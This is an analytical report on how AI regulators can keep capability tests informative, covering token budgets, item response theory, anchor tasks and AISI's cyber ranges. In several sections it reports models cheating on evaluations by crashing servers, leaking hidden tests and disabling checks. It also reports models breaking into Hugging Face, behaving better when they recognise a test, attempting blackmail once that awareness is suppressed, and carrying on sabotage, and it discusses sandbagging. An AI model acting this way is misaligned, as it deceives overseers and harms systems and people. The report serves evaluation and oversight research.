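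Newer models gain more from a larger token budget, which is important for a regulator that tracks progress. AISI estimates that the best models' cyber time horizon is roughly 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens per task and about 14 hours with 50 million. The difference is nearly three doublings, or about 13 months of progress at the 4.7-month doubling time AISI had estimated with the smaller budget. The 14-hour estimate calls for caution because it exceeds the length of the longest tasks in the suite, which take an expert about 12 hours.

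The token budget also affects the trend. For models released over the past year, the trend line for their time horizons is about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. A regulator that kept the smaller budget to stay consistent would have underestimated both the current danger and how fast it was growing.

AISI now tests models at several budgets and wants to define a "minimum informative" budget for each test, beyond which a model stops solving harder tasks. This may already be possible for some models on The Last Ones. An early version of Mythos Preview was still improving at 100 million tokens, but McFadyen and colleagues found that a later version levelled off before reaching 100 million, at a high average number of steps. On the narrow cyber tasks, all ten models they examined were still improving at the limit.

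### Cheating during the test

A more capable model is also better at finding ways to pass a test without doing the task. Hamin and Edelman of CAISI define evaluation cheating as exploiting a gap between what a task is meant to measure and how the testers built it, in a way that invalidates the measurement. The definition applies whether or not the model broke a rule or understood that the testers would object. In either case, a score that doesn't reflect the skill being tested misleads the regulator.

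CAISI used an AI tool to search records of its past tests and published the results in late 2025. On Cybench, the set of hacking competition tasks, models had searched the internet for flags and published solutions. On SWE-bench Verified, they had looked up later versions of the code or switched off checks that their code would have failed. Successes from each of these methods made up only 0.1% to 0.3% of the records.

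The cheating rate was much higher, 4.8%, on an internal test that asks models to exploit known security flaws. Models had flooded the target server with traffic until it crashed, without using the flaw. If a model succeeded in 20% of attempts overall, cheating at that rate would account for nearly a quarter of its successes. All of these figures are lower bounds, because the search may have missed some cases. Crashing a server this way doesn't show that a model can exploit the flaw, but it does real damage, so a regulator should record the result separately rather than delete it.

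The evidence suggests that cheating increases with capability. NIST describes an experiment in which researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic made impossible versions of common benchmarks, so that a model could pass only by cheating. Some leading models cheated in most cases, and more capable models generally cheated more. Cheating is probably less common on ordinary tasks, which a model can pass honestly. But if cheating accounts for a larger share of the score with each generation, scores will rise faster than skill.

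By mid-2026, cheating had made the estimate of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon almost useless. METR (2026) detected more cheating by this model than by any other public model it had tested on the same harness. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed the secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

METR's estimate depended on how it counted these attempts. METR usually counts them as failures, which gave a 50% time horizon of about 11.3 hours, with a 95% interval of 5 to 40 hours. Counting them as successes raised the estimate to more than 270 hours, which Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* equates to nearly seven weeks of full-time human work. When METR left the attempts out, it had no data for several of its most informative long tasks, and the estimate was 71 hours, with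 an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours.

The 11.3-hour estimate may be too low because it counts cheating attempts as failures, and the model might have been able to solve those tasks honestly. Counting them as successes makes 270 hours too high, since it treats exploiting a flaw in the test as skill at software development. METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. The highest is at least 24 times the lowest, a difference of more than four and a half doublings, or about a year and a half of progress if the time horizon doubles every four months. For GPT-5.4, the choice of method had changed the estimate only from about 13 hours to 6.

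METR still concluded that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models at software and research tasks. It based this on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. The conclusion may well be right, but a regulator reasoning this way would rely on the developer's data and assume that the new model followed the trend.

Testers can reduce cheating by closing loopholes, stating clearly in the task what the model may not do, and reading the records of successful attempts. Clear rules help only if the model follows them. If a loophole stays open, honest models score lower than equally able ones that use it. The best remedy is to fix the flaw and run the task again, which can show whether the model has the skill, though it also sends the task to the developer's servers a second time.

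Models can also look for answers outside the test environment. NIST reports that the scores of models that could search the internet fell by about 15% when Scale AI blocked access to Hugging Face, a website that hosts many benchmarks. In July 2026, OpenAI models taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face's systems.

A regulator has to keep its answers secret from the model as well as from the developer. If the regulator is testing whether a model can break into computers, a password or private web page may not keep that model out. The regulator should keep the answer key and scoring software on a machine with no connection to the test network, and do the scoring after the model has stopped running. For capture-the-flag tasks, it can also generate new flags for each run so that answers from earlier runs no longer work.

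### A model can recognise a test it has never seen

Secrecy keeps the tasks from the developer, but the model still has to read them and may detect that they are artificial. For example, a simulated company may have too few employees, or a request may be too neat to come from a real user. Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. Researchers measure it by asking the model whether a task is a test, reading its written reasoning, or examining its internal activity.

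*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measures how well models can tell tests from ordinary use. It showed 12 models 413 records of tests and 333 of ordinary use, and asked up to five questions about each record, such as whether the user seemed to have a genuine need. A record's score is the share of answers that point to a test. The paper then calculates the chance that a randomly chosen test scores higher than a randomly chosen record of ordinary use. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect recognition gives 1.

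The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. Within each of the three commercial families, the newest model scored highest. Scores rose from 0.76 to 0.89 for Anthropic's models, from 0.76 to 0.87 for Google's and from 0.78 to 0.83 for OpenAI's. Part of Anthropic's rise may be due to model size rather than release date, because the series starts with Haiku, a small model, and ends with Opus, a large one. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) had found that awareness increases with size across 15 models with public weights.

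The method's results depend on the questions used. A set that works well for one model can lower another's score by up to 0.08, so Li and colleagues chose the questions separately for each model. The results also depend on which company's model took part in the recorded conversations, because conversations with Claude look more like ordinary use to every model. If these effects aren't corrected, they can be larger than the differences between the models. Li and colleagues also had to assume that the models answered honestly.

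A model that can recognise a test when asked may never consider the possibility unprompted. Many developers therefore count how often a model mentions in its written reasoning that it may be in a test. These counts have risen. *Where we are on evaluation awareness*, an online review, says that Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned this in 10–15% of behavioural tests, compared with 1–3% for earlier models. Li and colleagues cite Anthropic's own report on the same model, which gives a rise from 20% to 80% during training. The two figures must come from different tests, so neither is a general rate for the model.

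A model can also recognize a test without saying so in its written reasoning. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, compared what six open models wrote with their internal activity. They gave each model 16 pairs of prompts. One prompt in each pair said the model was talking to a real user, and the other said it was talking to an AI evaluator. They averaged the differences in internal activity between the paired prompts to get a direction they could use to classify other prompts.

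In every model, the internal signal in at least one layer separated tests from ordinary use with a score above 0.7 on the same scale. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's answers showed no sign of awareness of being tested, and the signal for a prompt was almost unrelated to what the model wrote about it. The signal may partly reflect the style of the prompts, since benchmark questions read differently from real conversations. But when the researchers artificially strengthened it, some models mentioned tests more often, so it seems somewhat connected to awareness.

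Heidari and colleagues report that an outside evaluator declined to judge whether a frontier model was misaligned, because the model mentioned being tested so often that the results would have been unreliable.

### Does recognition change the results?

The most direct evidence that recognising a test affects a model's behaviour comes from suppressing that recognition. Researchers find the internal features that are active when a model suspects a test, switch them off and repeat the test. *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of May and June* describes an experiment in which a model had an opportunity to blackmail someone. The model said that it recognised the test in 71% of runs, and it never attempted blackmail. With the features switched off, that figure fell to 3%, and the model attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs. The talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* describes a similar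 result from Anthropic's report on Sonnet 4.5.

These experiments suggest that some models behave better because they detect signs that they are being tested. But switching off internal features can disturb a model in other ways, which may account for part of the increase in bad behaviour. To rule this out, researchers need to switch off unrelated features of similar strength and check whether behaviour stays the same.

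According to Bharadwaj's summary, AISI and the research company Goodfire found that newer open models mention tests more often, and that this makes the models look safer than they are. If so, a regulator could see safety scores improve from one generation to the next while behaviour in ordinary use stayed the same.

Other researchers have found much weaker effects. Knecht and colleagues (2026) added remarks about being tested to the written reasoning of open models, or removed them, and looked at how the answers changed. According to *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), the effects were small at most. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites a 2025 study of 25 models in which only five complied with requests at noticeably different rates when they believed they were being observed.

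The two sets of results may be compatible. Editing a model's written reasoning changes the text about the test, but the model may still recognise the test internally. The experiments also measure different things. A model with no tendency to do anything harmful will behave the same way whether or not it recognises a test.

The score also depends on how the model interprets the test's purpose. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* tested the open model Qwen3-32B on a set of safety questions. The model complied 24 to 46 percentage points more often when its reasoning described the request as a test of its ability to follow instructions than when it described the request as a test of its boundaries. A single measure of awareness would combine these cases, even though they affect the score in opposite directions.

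For a regulator, a model's awareness that it is being tested is therefore most serious in tests of behaviour, such as whether the model refuses dangerous requests or tries to deceive its users. A capture-the-flag task is obviously a test, but the model's awareness of that doesn't make the result less valid as long as it performs as well as it can.

### Deliberate underperformance

A model might deliberately underperform on a test, which researchers call sandbagging. This would cause the most dangerous kind of error in a capability test, by making a strong model look weak. A developer could train a model to sandbag, or the model could do it because a high score would conflict with some aim of its own.

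Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, checked whether GPT-5.5 would sandbag, or deliberately do badly on a test. It made the model understand that high scores might lead the developer to block its release or remove some of its knowledge. OpenAI reports that the model still scored 100% on two versions of the test and 99.6% on another. But in 52% of these attempts, its reasoning showed signs that it suspected its alignment was being tested. Apollo found no such signs when it removed the incentive to do badly.

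The result is reassuring about that model in that situation, but it would be stronger evidence if the model had not suspected it was being tested. A model that recognised a test for sandbagging would have a reason to answer correctly there and underperform elsewhere. No evidence so far shows a frontier model spontaneously concealing a dangerous ability from a regulator. However, a test can rule out such concealment only if the model doesn't recognise the test, and newer models are better at recognising tests.

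Evaluators can look for a hidden ability by fine-tuning the model on the task, which may bring out skills it doesn't show when asked. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) cites another method, which adds random noise inside the model. Noise normally makes a model worse, so if the score goes up, the model was probably holding back. Both methods need deeper access to the model than users ordinarily get through its developer's servers.

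Testers can also make a test harder for the model to recognise. AISI has built a tool that simulates realistic working conditions for alignment tests, but realistic detail may not be enough. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* found that whether open models recognised a test depended more on how plausible the task was than on how realistic the surroundings were. Removing instructions that encouraged a model to reflect on its own situation eliminated the signs of test awareness, even in capable models.

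Testers can also start from real conversations, delete the last reply and let the model under test write a new one. Li and colleagues found that traces of the original model remain even when testers replace several messages, and that these traces affect how much the conversation seems like a test. Real conversations are also of little use for testing dangerous requests that few users make.

AISI started models partway through an act of sabotage to see whether they would carry on. It reports that Mythos Preview actively continued 7% of the time, compared with 4% for Sonnet 4.6, 3% for Opus 4.6 and 0% for Opus 4.7. Opus 4.7 may be better behaved, or it may have recognised the test more often, and the rates alone can't show which. Publishing a measure of test awareness alongside each result, as Li and colleagues recommend, would help readers judge.

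Reading a model's reasoning remains the most practical check for outside evaluators, and OpenAI has given METR and Apollo access to it since GPT-5. This works only as long as developers don't train models to produce innocent-looking reasoning. METR was somewhat reassured by how openly GPT-5.6 Sol cheated, because this suggested that OpenAI would also detect worse tendencies. It said it could worry more about a later model that showed far fewer signs of misbehaviour, since that model might have learned to avoid detection. METR thinks pre-release testing can't settle the question without deep access to the developer's internal systems.

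## How can scores stay comparable when the tasks keep changing?

A regulator that replaces its tasks can't directly compare percentage scores from the old and new versions. Exam boards have the same problem, because they write new questions each year for candidates who compete for the same university places. Many use item response theory, a set of statistical methods that estimate each question's difficulty separately from each test-taker's ability.

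A common version gives the chance of a correct answer as

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the test-taker's ability and b is the question's difficulty, on the same scale. When the two are equal, the chance of success is 50%. The discrimination, a, sets how quickly that chance rises with ability. If a is 1, a test-taker succeeds 73% of the time when its ability is one unit above the difficulty, and 95% of the time when it is three units above. Georg Rasch published a simpler version in 1960 that gives every question the same a. *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026) sets out both versions with language models as the test-takers.

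### Why saturated tasks say little

The theory also includes a formula for how much information a task gives about a model's ability: a² × P × (1 − P). With a = 1, a task gives 0.25 units of information when the model succeeds half the time and 0.0475 units, about a fifth as much, when it succeeds 95% of the time. At a 99% success rate, it gives only about 4% as much as at 50%. A task that the model almost always fails is equally uninformative.

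The standard error of an ability estimate is 1 divided by the square root of the total information from the tasks. A hundred tasks that a model has a 50% chance of solving give a standard error of 0.2, while a hundred that it has a 95% chance of solving give 0.46. A regulator would need about 526 of the easier tasks to reduce the error to 0.2.

Test designers can use this to choose tasks. *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026) keeps a task only if at least one model in a reference group solves it between 20% and 80% of the time. The paper treats the information in the other tasks as negligible, which underrates those just outside the band. A task solved 81% of the time still carries about 60% of the maximum information. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) picks tasks to suit each model's estimated ability. Measuring a model to the same precision then takes fewer tasks,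 so a regulator would also reveal fewer of them.

### Linking two versions of a test

The formula depends only on the difference between θ and b, so the scale has no natural zero. The software often sets zero at the average ability of the models in the data. If the next group of models is stronger, zero represents a higher ability than before, and the same task receives a lower difficulty.

To put both versions on one scale, the regulator keeps some anchor tasks in both and compares their difficulties. This example uses three anchors.

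| Anchor task | Difficulty on old scale | Difficulty on new scale | Amount to add | New difficulty if the third task leaked | Amount to add |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.5 | −1.2 | 0.7 | −1.2 | 0.7 |
| B | 0.5 | −0.2 | 0.7 | −0.2 | 0.7 |
| C | 1.5 | 0.8 | 0.7 | −0.7 | 2.2 |

Without a leak, all three anchors give the same difference between the scales, 0.7. The regulator adds this to every new result, so a model with an ability of 1.1 on the new scale has 1.8 on the old one. The gaps between the anchors are unchanged, so the two scales use the same unit. If the gaps had all shrunk or grown in proportion, the regulator would have to multiply as well as add.

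If task C has leaked, the new models find it far easier than they should. The average amount to add rises to 1.2, which raises the same model's score to 2.3. Its predicted success rate on a task with a difficulty of 2 rises from 45% to 57%, although its other results are the same.

The error can also make a model look weaker than it is. Suppose developers had trained their models to fail task C, and its new difficulty came out as 2.3. The regulator would add only 0.2 and place the model at 1.3, half a unit below its true ability.

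The fault is easy to spot with these numbers. The median of the three amounts is still 0.7, and the average returns to 0.7 if the regulator leaves out task C. Using 20 anchors instead of three would also help, because the same leak would then shift the scale by only 0.075. But if all the anchors leaked together, their amounts could match and still be wrong.

*Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) uses a method that could help find drifting anchors. It takes the quarter of the questions whose difficulty varies least between languages, uses them to line up the scales, and tests each remaining question for a shift. A regulator could use the same method to compare generations of models instead of languages. The method relies on the questions that look most stable being sound, so it would also miss a leak that affected most of them.

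Anchors therefore need the strictest secrecy of any tasks in the suite. In a suite of 100 tasks, a leaked ordinary task can raise a model's score by at most one percentage point, but a leaked anchor can shift every model's score on the new version. The regulator also has to reuse anchors, which gives them more chances to leak than tasks it uses once.

### Limiting how often each task appears

Computer-based exams often choose each question according to the candidate's answers so far. Without a limit, the software would give the most informative questions to almost everyone, and candidates would share them with later candidates. Exam boards therefore cap each question's exposure, the share of candidates who see it. In one method, each time the software selects a question, it randomly decides whether to use it or move on to the next-best one. A 40-question exam with a 20% cap needs a pool of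 at least 200 questions. Boards also rotate their question pools and retire heavily used questions.

A cap works for human candidates because they forget most of the questions and tell only a few friends about the ones they half remember. An AI model retains nothing from the test unless someone trains it on the record, but the developer's servers can store every word, and the developer can train all its later models on that record.

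For a regulator, whether a company has ever received a task matters more than how often the task appears. If each test uses a random fifth of the tasks, then after ten tests of one company's models, the chance that the company has received any given task is 1 − 0.8^10, or about 89%. The regulator should keep a separate exposure record for each company, because a task that only one company has received may still be new to the others, as long as it has not spread through shared data or another model's output.

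The regulator could then give each company its own anchors, but it would need another way to put those anchors on a common scale, such as retesting old models. Suppose a model had an ability of 0.4 on the old scale and gets −0.3 on the new one. The model has not changed, so the regulator adds 0.7 to the new results, with no need for shared tasks. A model with fixed weights is a better reference than a human candidate, who may improve between exams. If its weights are public, the regulator can run it on its own computers without revealing anything to any developer.

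The disadvantage is that models with public weights are usually weaker than the best commercial ones. A reference model that solves 1% of the new tasks gives very little information about how hard they are.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI links whole benchmarks using models that were tested on more than one of them. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) describe the method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, which Google DeepMind funded. They collected 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. They then fitted the same S-shaped formula, using a model's average score on a benchmark in place of its chance of solving one task. If one group of models was tested on benchmarks A and B, and another on B and C, they can estimate how much harder C is than A.

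The paper fixes the scale by setting the difficulty of one old benchmark, WinoGrande, to 0 and its slope to 1. The current index instead sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, which fixes both the zero and the size of a unit. In Epoch AI's example, ARC-AGI and WeirdML are equally difficult on this scale, at 145.4, but a model needs about 13 more points to go from 20% to 80% on ARC-AGI and about 35 on WeirdML.

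Epoch AI recalculates the whole index when new results arrive, so a model's value can change without the model being retested. *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* describes a rough plan to keep the two fixed values as benchmarks are added, but Epoch AI also says it may revisit them. Recalculation causes few problems for research on long trends, but it would be awkward for a law that applied to models above a certain value, because it could suddenly move a model above that value.

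Small differences on the index mean little. In June, ProPakistani (2026) reported that Claude Fable 5 had taken first place, one point above GPT-5.5 Pro's 160. Near the middle of the curve, one point corresponds to about 2 percentage points on WeirdML and 5 on ARC-AGI.

The index is also least reliable for the newest models and tests. Ho and colleagues think it probably overestimates the difficulty of new benchmarks, because most models score close to zero on them. The index also depends on how testers group tasks into benchmarks. Splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its weight without changing any questions or answers. Item response theory avoids this problem when applied to individual questions, but many benchmarks publish only average scores.

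Anthropic built its own version for its system card on Claude Mythos Preview, using about 300 models and hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks. It warned that its scores could not be compared with Epoch AI's because the two datasets had too few models and tests in common. Most of the benchmarks were too easy for Mythos Preview, so the model's score was very uncertain. Anthropic estimated that its progress had sped up by a factor of 1.86 to 4.3, depending on the date from which it measured the change. A different reasonable choice of benchmarks would also have changed the result.

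Hudson (2026), of the Commonwealth Bank of Australia, drops old tests automatically in *Meta-Benchmarks for Financial-Services LLM Evaluation*. He weights each benchmark by how far it separates the ten best recent models, how many recent models have taken it and how new those models are. He multiplies the three numbers, so a benchmark that scores 0.9, 0.2 and 0.3 gets a weight of 0.054. This method suits a bank choosing among current models, but is less suitable for a regulator because the mix of tests changes between periods and a secret test that few models have taken would get almost no weight.

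### LiveBench and its dated releases

LiveBench, a public benchmark for language models, retests every model on its list when the questions change, so it doesn't need a link between old and new scores. White, Dooley and colleagues (2024) planned to replace about a sixth of its 1,000 questions each month, starting with the oldest and easiest tasks, so that the whole set would turn over in roughly six months. They publish new questions a month late, which keeps about a sixth of the set private at any time. They also limit the list to 50 models, so retesting on about 200 new questions a month requires at most 10,000 answers.

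According to Epoch AI's *LiveBench* page, each release keeps the tasks and scoring fixed, so scores are comparable within that release. They are not comparable between releases, because replacing the easiest questions makes the test harder. Suppose a model solves 60% of all the questions and 90% of the sixth that will be replaced. If it solves 45% of the replacements, its score falls to 52.5% even though its ability hasn't changed.

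A regulator could link neighbouring releases through the five-sixths of the questions they share. After six months, no questions from the starting set would remain, so the regulator would have to add up six links, each with its own error. If each link has an independent standard error of 0.2, the total standard error is about 0.5. Keeping a few well-protected anchor questions for longer would reduce this error.

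### METR's revision and correction

METR bases a task's difficulty on how long the task takes a person, rather than estimating it from the models' results. In its formula, difficulty is the logarithm of that time, and a model's ability is the logarithm of its time horizon. METR can therefore place a new task on the scale as soon as it knows the human time, without any anchors. But this assumes that tasks of the same length are about equally hard for a model, and that METR knows the times accurately.

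When METR moved from Time Horizon 1.0 to 1.1 in January 2026, it updated 53 tasks, added 73 and removed 15, which raised the total from 170 to 228 (METR, *Time Horizon 1.1*, 2026). The number of tasks lasting at least eight hours rose from 14 to 31, though METR had measured human times for only five of the 31 and estimated the rest.

Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon rose from 4 hours 49 minutes to 5 hours 20 minutes. The additional long tasks narrowed the estimate's 95% interval from about 2–21 hours to 3–12 hours. METR had already doubted the old upper limit when it announced the first figure in *Claude Opus 4.5 achieves 50% time horizon of around 4 hrs 49*, saying it would be surprised by a horizon above 20 hours.

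METR changed its testing software when it changed its tasks, so it ran five models on the old tasks with both the old and new software. Opus 4.5 scored 289 minutes with the old software and 270 with the new. The new software therefore doesn't explain the rise to 320 minutes, which came from the new tasks or from chance.

The estimates for other models changed much more. GPT-5's time horizon rose from 138 minutes to 214, while the horizon for the first version of GPT-4 fell from 5.4 minutes to 3.5. The revision therefore took GPT-5's horizon from about 26 times as long as GPT-4's to about 61 times, although neither model had changed. The doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulties, because it had no strict rule for selecting them.

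On 3 March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in its analysis. The software had penalised steep curves, so the fitted success rates fell too slowly as tasks got longer. For strong models, this moved the 50% success point towards longer tasks. According to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), the correction cut recent models' horizons by up to 20%. A full 20% cut would take Opus 4.5 from 320 minutes to 256, below its value before the new tasks.

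METR then checked how much other reasonable choices would affect the results. Using different curves changed Claude Opus 4.6's horizon by a factor of about 1.5. When METR counted the model's failures on tasks under 15 minutes as successes, the horizon fell from 12 hours to 9 because the added successes made the curve steeper.

METR also recalculated the horizons without the 34 public tasks. Most horizons changed by 5–10%, but Opus 4.6's fell by 40%, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. A handful of tasks caused this drop, as almost all of the model's advantage over Opus 4.5 on the public tasks came from the five RE-Bench problems in METR's suite. Anthropic said that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR's simple checks found no sign of memorisation. Opus 4.6 is also good at similar problems elsewhere, so skill is a more likely explanation for its results than a leak.

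### Limits of a common scale

Exam boards can estimate a question's difficulty from thousands of candidates, but a regulator may have only ten models. If the discrimination a is 1 and each model tries an anchor task once, the standard error of the task's estimated difficulty is at least 0.63. The difference between its old and new estimates then has a standard error of about 0.9, and the regulator needs about 20 anchors to reduce the link's standard error to 0.2. Repeated attempts help, but only by measuring those ten models' performance more precisely.

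Ten models may also provide less evidence than ten unrelated candidates. Developers build new models from old ones and train them on much of the same text, so related models tend to fail the same tasks. If their deviations from the expected result on a task are correlated at 0.5, ten models provide about as much information as 1.8 independent ones.

Old models also become unavailable, which is partly why METR re-estimated only 14 of its 33 models for the new version. It had run the new tasks on an early GPT-4 and on o1-preview just before OpenAI withdrew them, but only with the old software.

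Giving each model a single ability also means that a stronger model must have a better chance on every task, which AISI's results contradict. LSIRM, the method in *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions*, relaxes this assumption by placing models and tasks on a map and adjusting each predicted success rate for the distance between the model and the task. *A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026), from the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, estimates four abilities instead of one: abstract puzzles, scientific knowledge, long practical tasks and older question-answering tests.

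The four-ability version predicted missing scores much better than a single scale did. But the researchers had scores for only 6% of the combinations of test-taker and benchmark. Repeated runs gave different sets of abilities until the researchers added assumptions, for example that each new model in a family tends to be better than the last. Even then, four of the ten runs placed the human comparison groups and some older models differently. Nobody had run the main older question-answering tests on the newest models, so those models' positions on that scale came from the assumptions.

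A regulator is better off with a separate scale for each danger than with one scale for everything. Epoch AI publishes separate indices for maths, software and cybersecurity alongside its general one. A cybersecurity scale still combines several skills, but it prevents a gain in biology from hiding a loss in cybersecurity. However, each separate scale has fewer tasks and therefore larger errors.

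### Rules for revising a suite

Every published score should carry a version number that covers the tasks, scoring, harness, token budget and analysis. The regulator should change the main version number whenever scores need converting, and explain each change in a dated log. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* does much of this. It shows versions 1.0 and 1.1 separately, lists the March correction, and warns that values above 16 hours are unreliable.

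The regulator should change one thing at a time if possible. On 8 July 2026, Android Developers' *Changelog* (2026) recorded new models, archived models and a move to new testing software for the same coding benchmark. Readers can separate the effects of these changes only if the testers ran some of the same models on both the old and new software, as METR did.

When the definition of a score changes, the regulator should recalculate the old results too. Releasebot's *Arena AI Release Notes* (2026) reports that Arena AI, which ranks models, promised to do this after it redefined its measure of how reliably models use the command line. Recalculating requires the full records of past runs, which also let a regulator correct a wrong answer key without sending the tasks to a developer again.

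Neighbouring versions should share at least 20 anchor tasks, spread across the range of difficulty. Models of both generations should solve each one between about 20% and 80% of the time. Anchors saturate like other tasks, so the regulator has to introduce replacements while the old ones still work. It should mix anchors with ordinary tasks so that developers can't tell which are which, and recalculate the link between versions leaving out one anchor at a time. It should also keep a reserve of anchors that it runs only on its own computers.

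The regulator needs a small group of reference models to retest, including some with public weights. Its agreements with developers should require them to give notice before withdrawing a model, so that the regulator can run the next version's tasks on it first. If those tasks aren't ready, the regulator can at least run the current anchors more often and store the results.

The regulator also has to convert its pass marks to the new scale. In the example with three anchors, a danger threshold of 1.5 on the old scale becomes 0.8 on the new one. If the regulator missed the leak, it would set the threshold at 0.3 and restrict a model at 0.5, even though that model is below the correct threshold of 0.8. Before a new version takes effect, the regulator should therefore score recent models under both versions and check whether any decision would change.

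## How can a regulator build new tests as fast as models outgrow them?

A regulator can link an old version of a suite to a new one only if the new one is ready in time. AISI has tracked models' hacking abilities since 2023 and has built harder tests as models improved. It started with chat-based questions, then adapted capture-the-flag tasks from public competitions. Ghanem (2025), in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, explained that those tasks were too simple, unrealistic, and poor at representing the monitoring real defenders use. AISI therefore began building its own cyber ranges, and in 2026 models solved one that AISI had expected to last into the next year.

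### The Last Ones

In The Last Ones, a model has to steal data from a protected database inside a simulated company network. It works from a machine running Kali Linux, an operating system that comes with hacking tools. It must explore the network, exploit weaknesses, steal login details and move from one machine to the next. The attack has 32 steps, grouped into nine milestones that McFadyen and colleagues use to score how far a run gets.

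Mythos Preview first finished the range in April 2026, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. A month later, a newer checkpoint of the same model succeeded in 6 of 10 and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. With so few attempts, chance could explain the checkpoint's improvement, but both models could clearly finish the range.

AISI had expected this, writing in April that ranges without defences would soon be so easy that their results would no longer distinguish the best models or show a trend. It planned new ranges with active monitoring, attack-detection software on individual machines, and real-time incident response.

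### Zero Energy

AISI then built a series of harder ranges. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports the results for the hardest, which simulates the network of a company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing this range with help from SpecterOps, an American security firm. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), Britain's cybersecurity authority, reviewed the design.

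The network has separate account systems for the company's offices, its administrators and its researchers. Its protections include single sign-on, a dedicated machine for administrators and signed or encrypted internal traffic, according to Help Net Security. A model starts on a Kali Linux machine with access to the network but no account. To succeed, it must obtain the hash of the main administrator's password in the research part. An attacker can reuse that hash to take control there. AISI told the models this goal but gave no hints.

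AISI's earlier ranges contained a weak path for the model to find, but Zero Energy had none. Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*, which relies on another outlet's summary, reports that the NCSC's reviewers found no complete route to the goal. AISI tested three OpenAI models with their cyber safeguards switched off.

| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
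|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | n/a | n/a |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

A twelfth run of GPT-6 Astra ended early because of an unrelated infrastructure problem. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its attempts. At the 95% confidence level, that is compatible with a true success rate as low as 78%, so the model is reliable at this task but not necessarily perfect. Both Astra models formed hypotheses, tested them with experiments, and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen models do in its earlier ranges.

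Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had predicted no model released in 2026 would solve the range. GPT-6.2 Astra solved it, and its fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy*, a Romanian news report, adds that AISI repeatedly raised its forecasts during the year, but progress was still faster than it predicted.

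The forecast may have failed before the range was ready. GPT-6 Astra, which could solve the range, came out in early September. If AISI began work after Mythos Preview's result in April, as its post suggests, it can't have finished a five-month project much before mid-September.

The test was still useful. AISI said the results support OpenAI's judgement that both Astra models meet its "Critical" threshold for cyber capability, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). But the success rate was already perfect, so only secondary measures such as time and cost could show whether the next model is more dangerous.

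### The misconfiguration and other caveats

A mistake in a router's settings let the models disguise their connections as coming from inside the network, so they could reach protected servers without first breaking into the machines on its outer edge. They still had no login details, but AISI had not intended to give them this advantage. Diario TI reports that AISI's review had missed the error.

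The results therefore show what the models can do once they can reach internal systems, but not whether they could have reached those systems from outside. GPT-5.6 Sol probably had the same advantage, and if so, the error alone doesn't explain why the Astra models succeeded. Mathur writes in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that AISI will strengthen the network's isolation in the next version and test two starting positions, one outside the network and one inside.

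Zero Energy also had no security team, human or AI, to watch the network or respond to the attack. AISI had switched off Credential Guard, a Windows feature that protects stored login details, because it didn't work well with the range's virtual machines. The software lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards.

Other differences may have made the range harder to attack than a real target. It had no staff who might fall for a fake message and no forgotten old machines, which give attackers extra ways in. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* reports that the NCSC thinks the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. But Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, warned against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team.

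AISI calls its findings "a floor, not a ceiling", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack ‘hardest’ British cybersecurity test*. A better harness, a larger budget or a human partner might improve the models' performance.

Leaving out a planted route makes a range more realistic but harder to score. AISI can count completed steps in The Last Ones because it designed them, and SpecterOps' *Cyber Ranges for AI* advertises environments with "known completion paths". Without such a path, testers can't be sure the range is solvable until someone solves it, and they have no fixed list of steps for partial credit. A count of solved runs would be zero whether GPT-5.6 Sol came close to the goal or made no progress. Testers could reduce this problem by recording which machines and accounts each run captured.

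### How much harder does a new test have to be?

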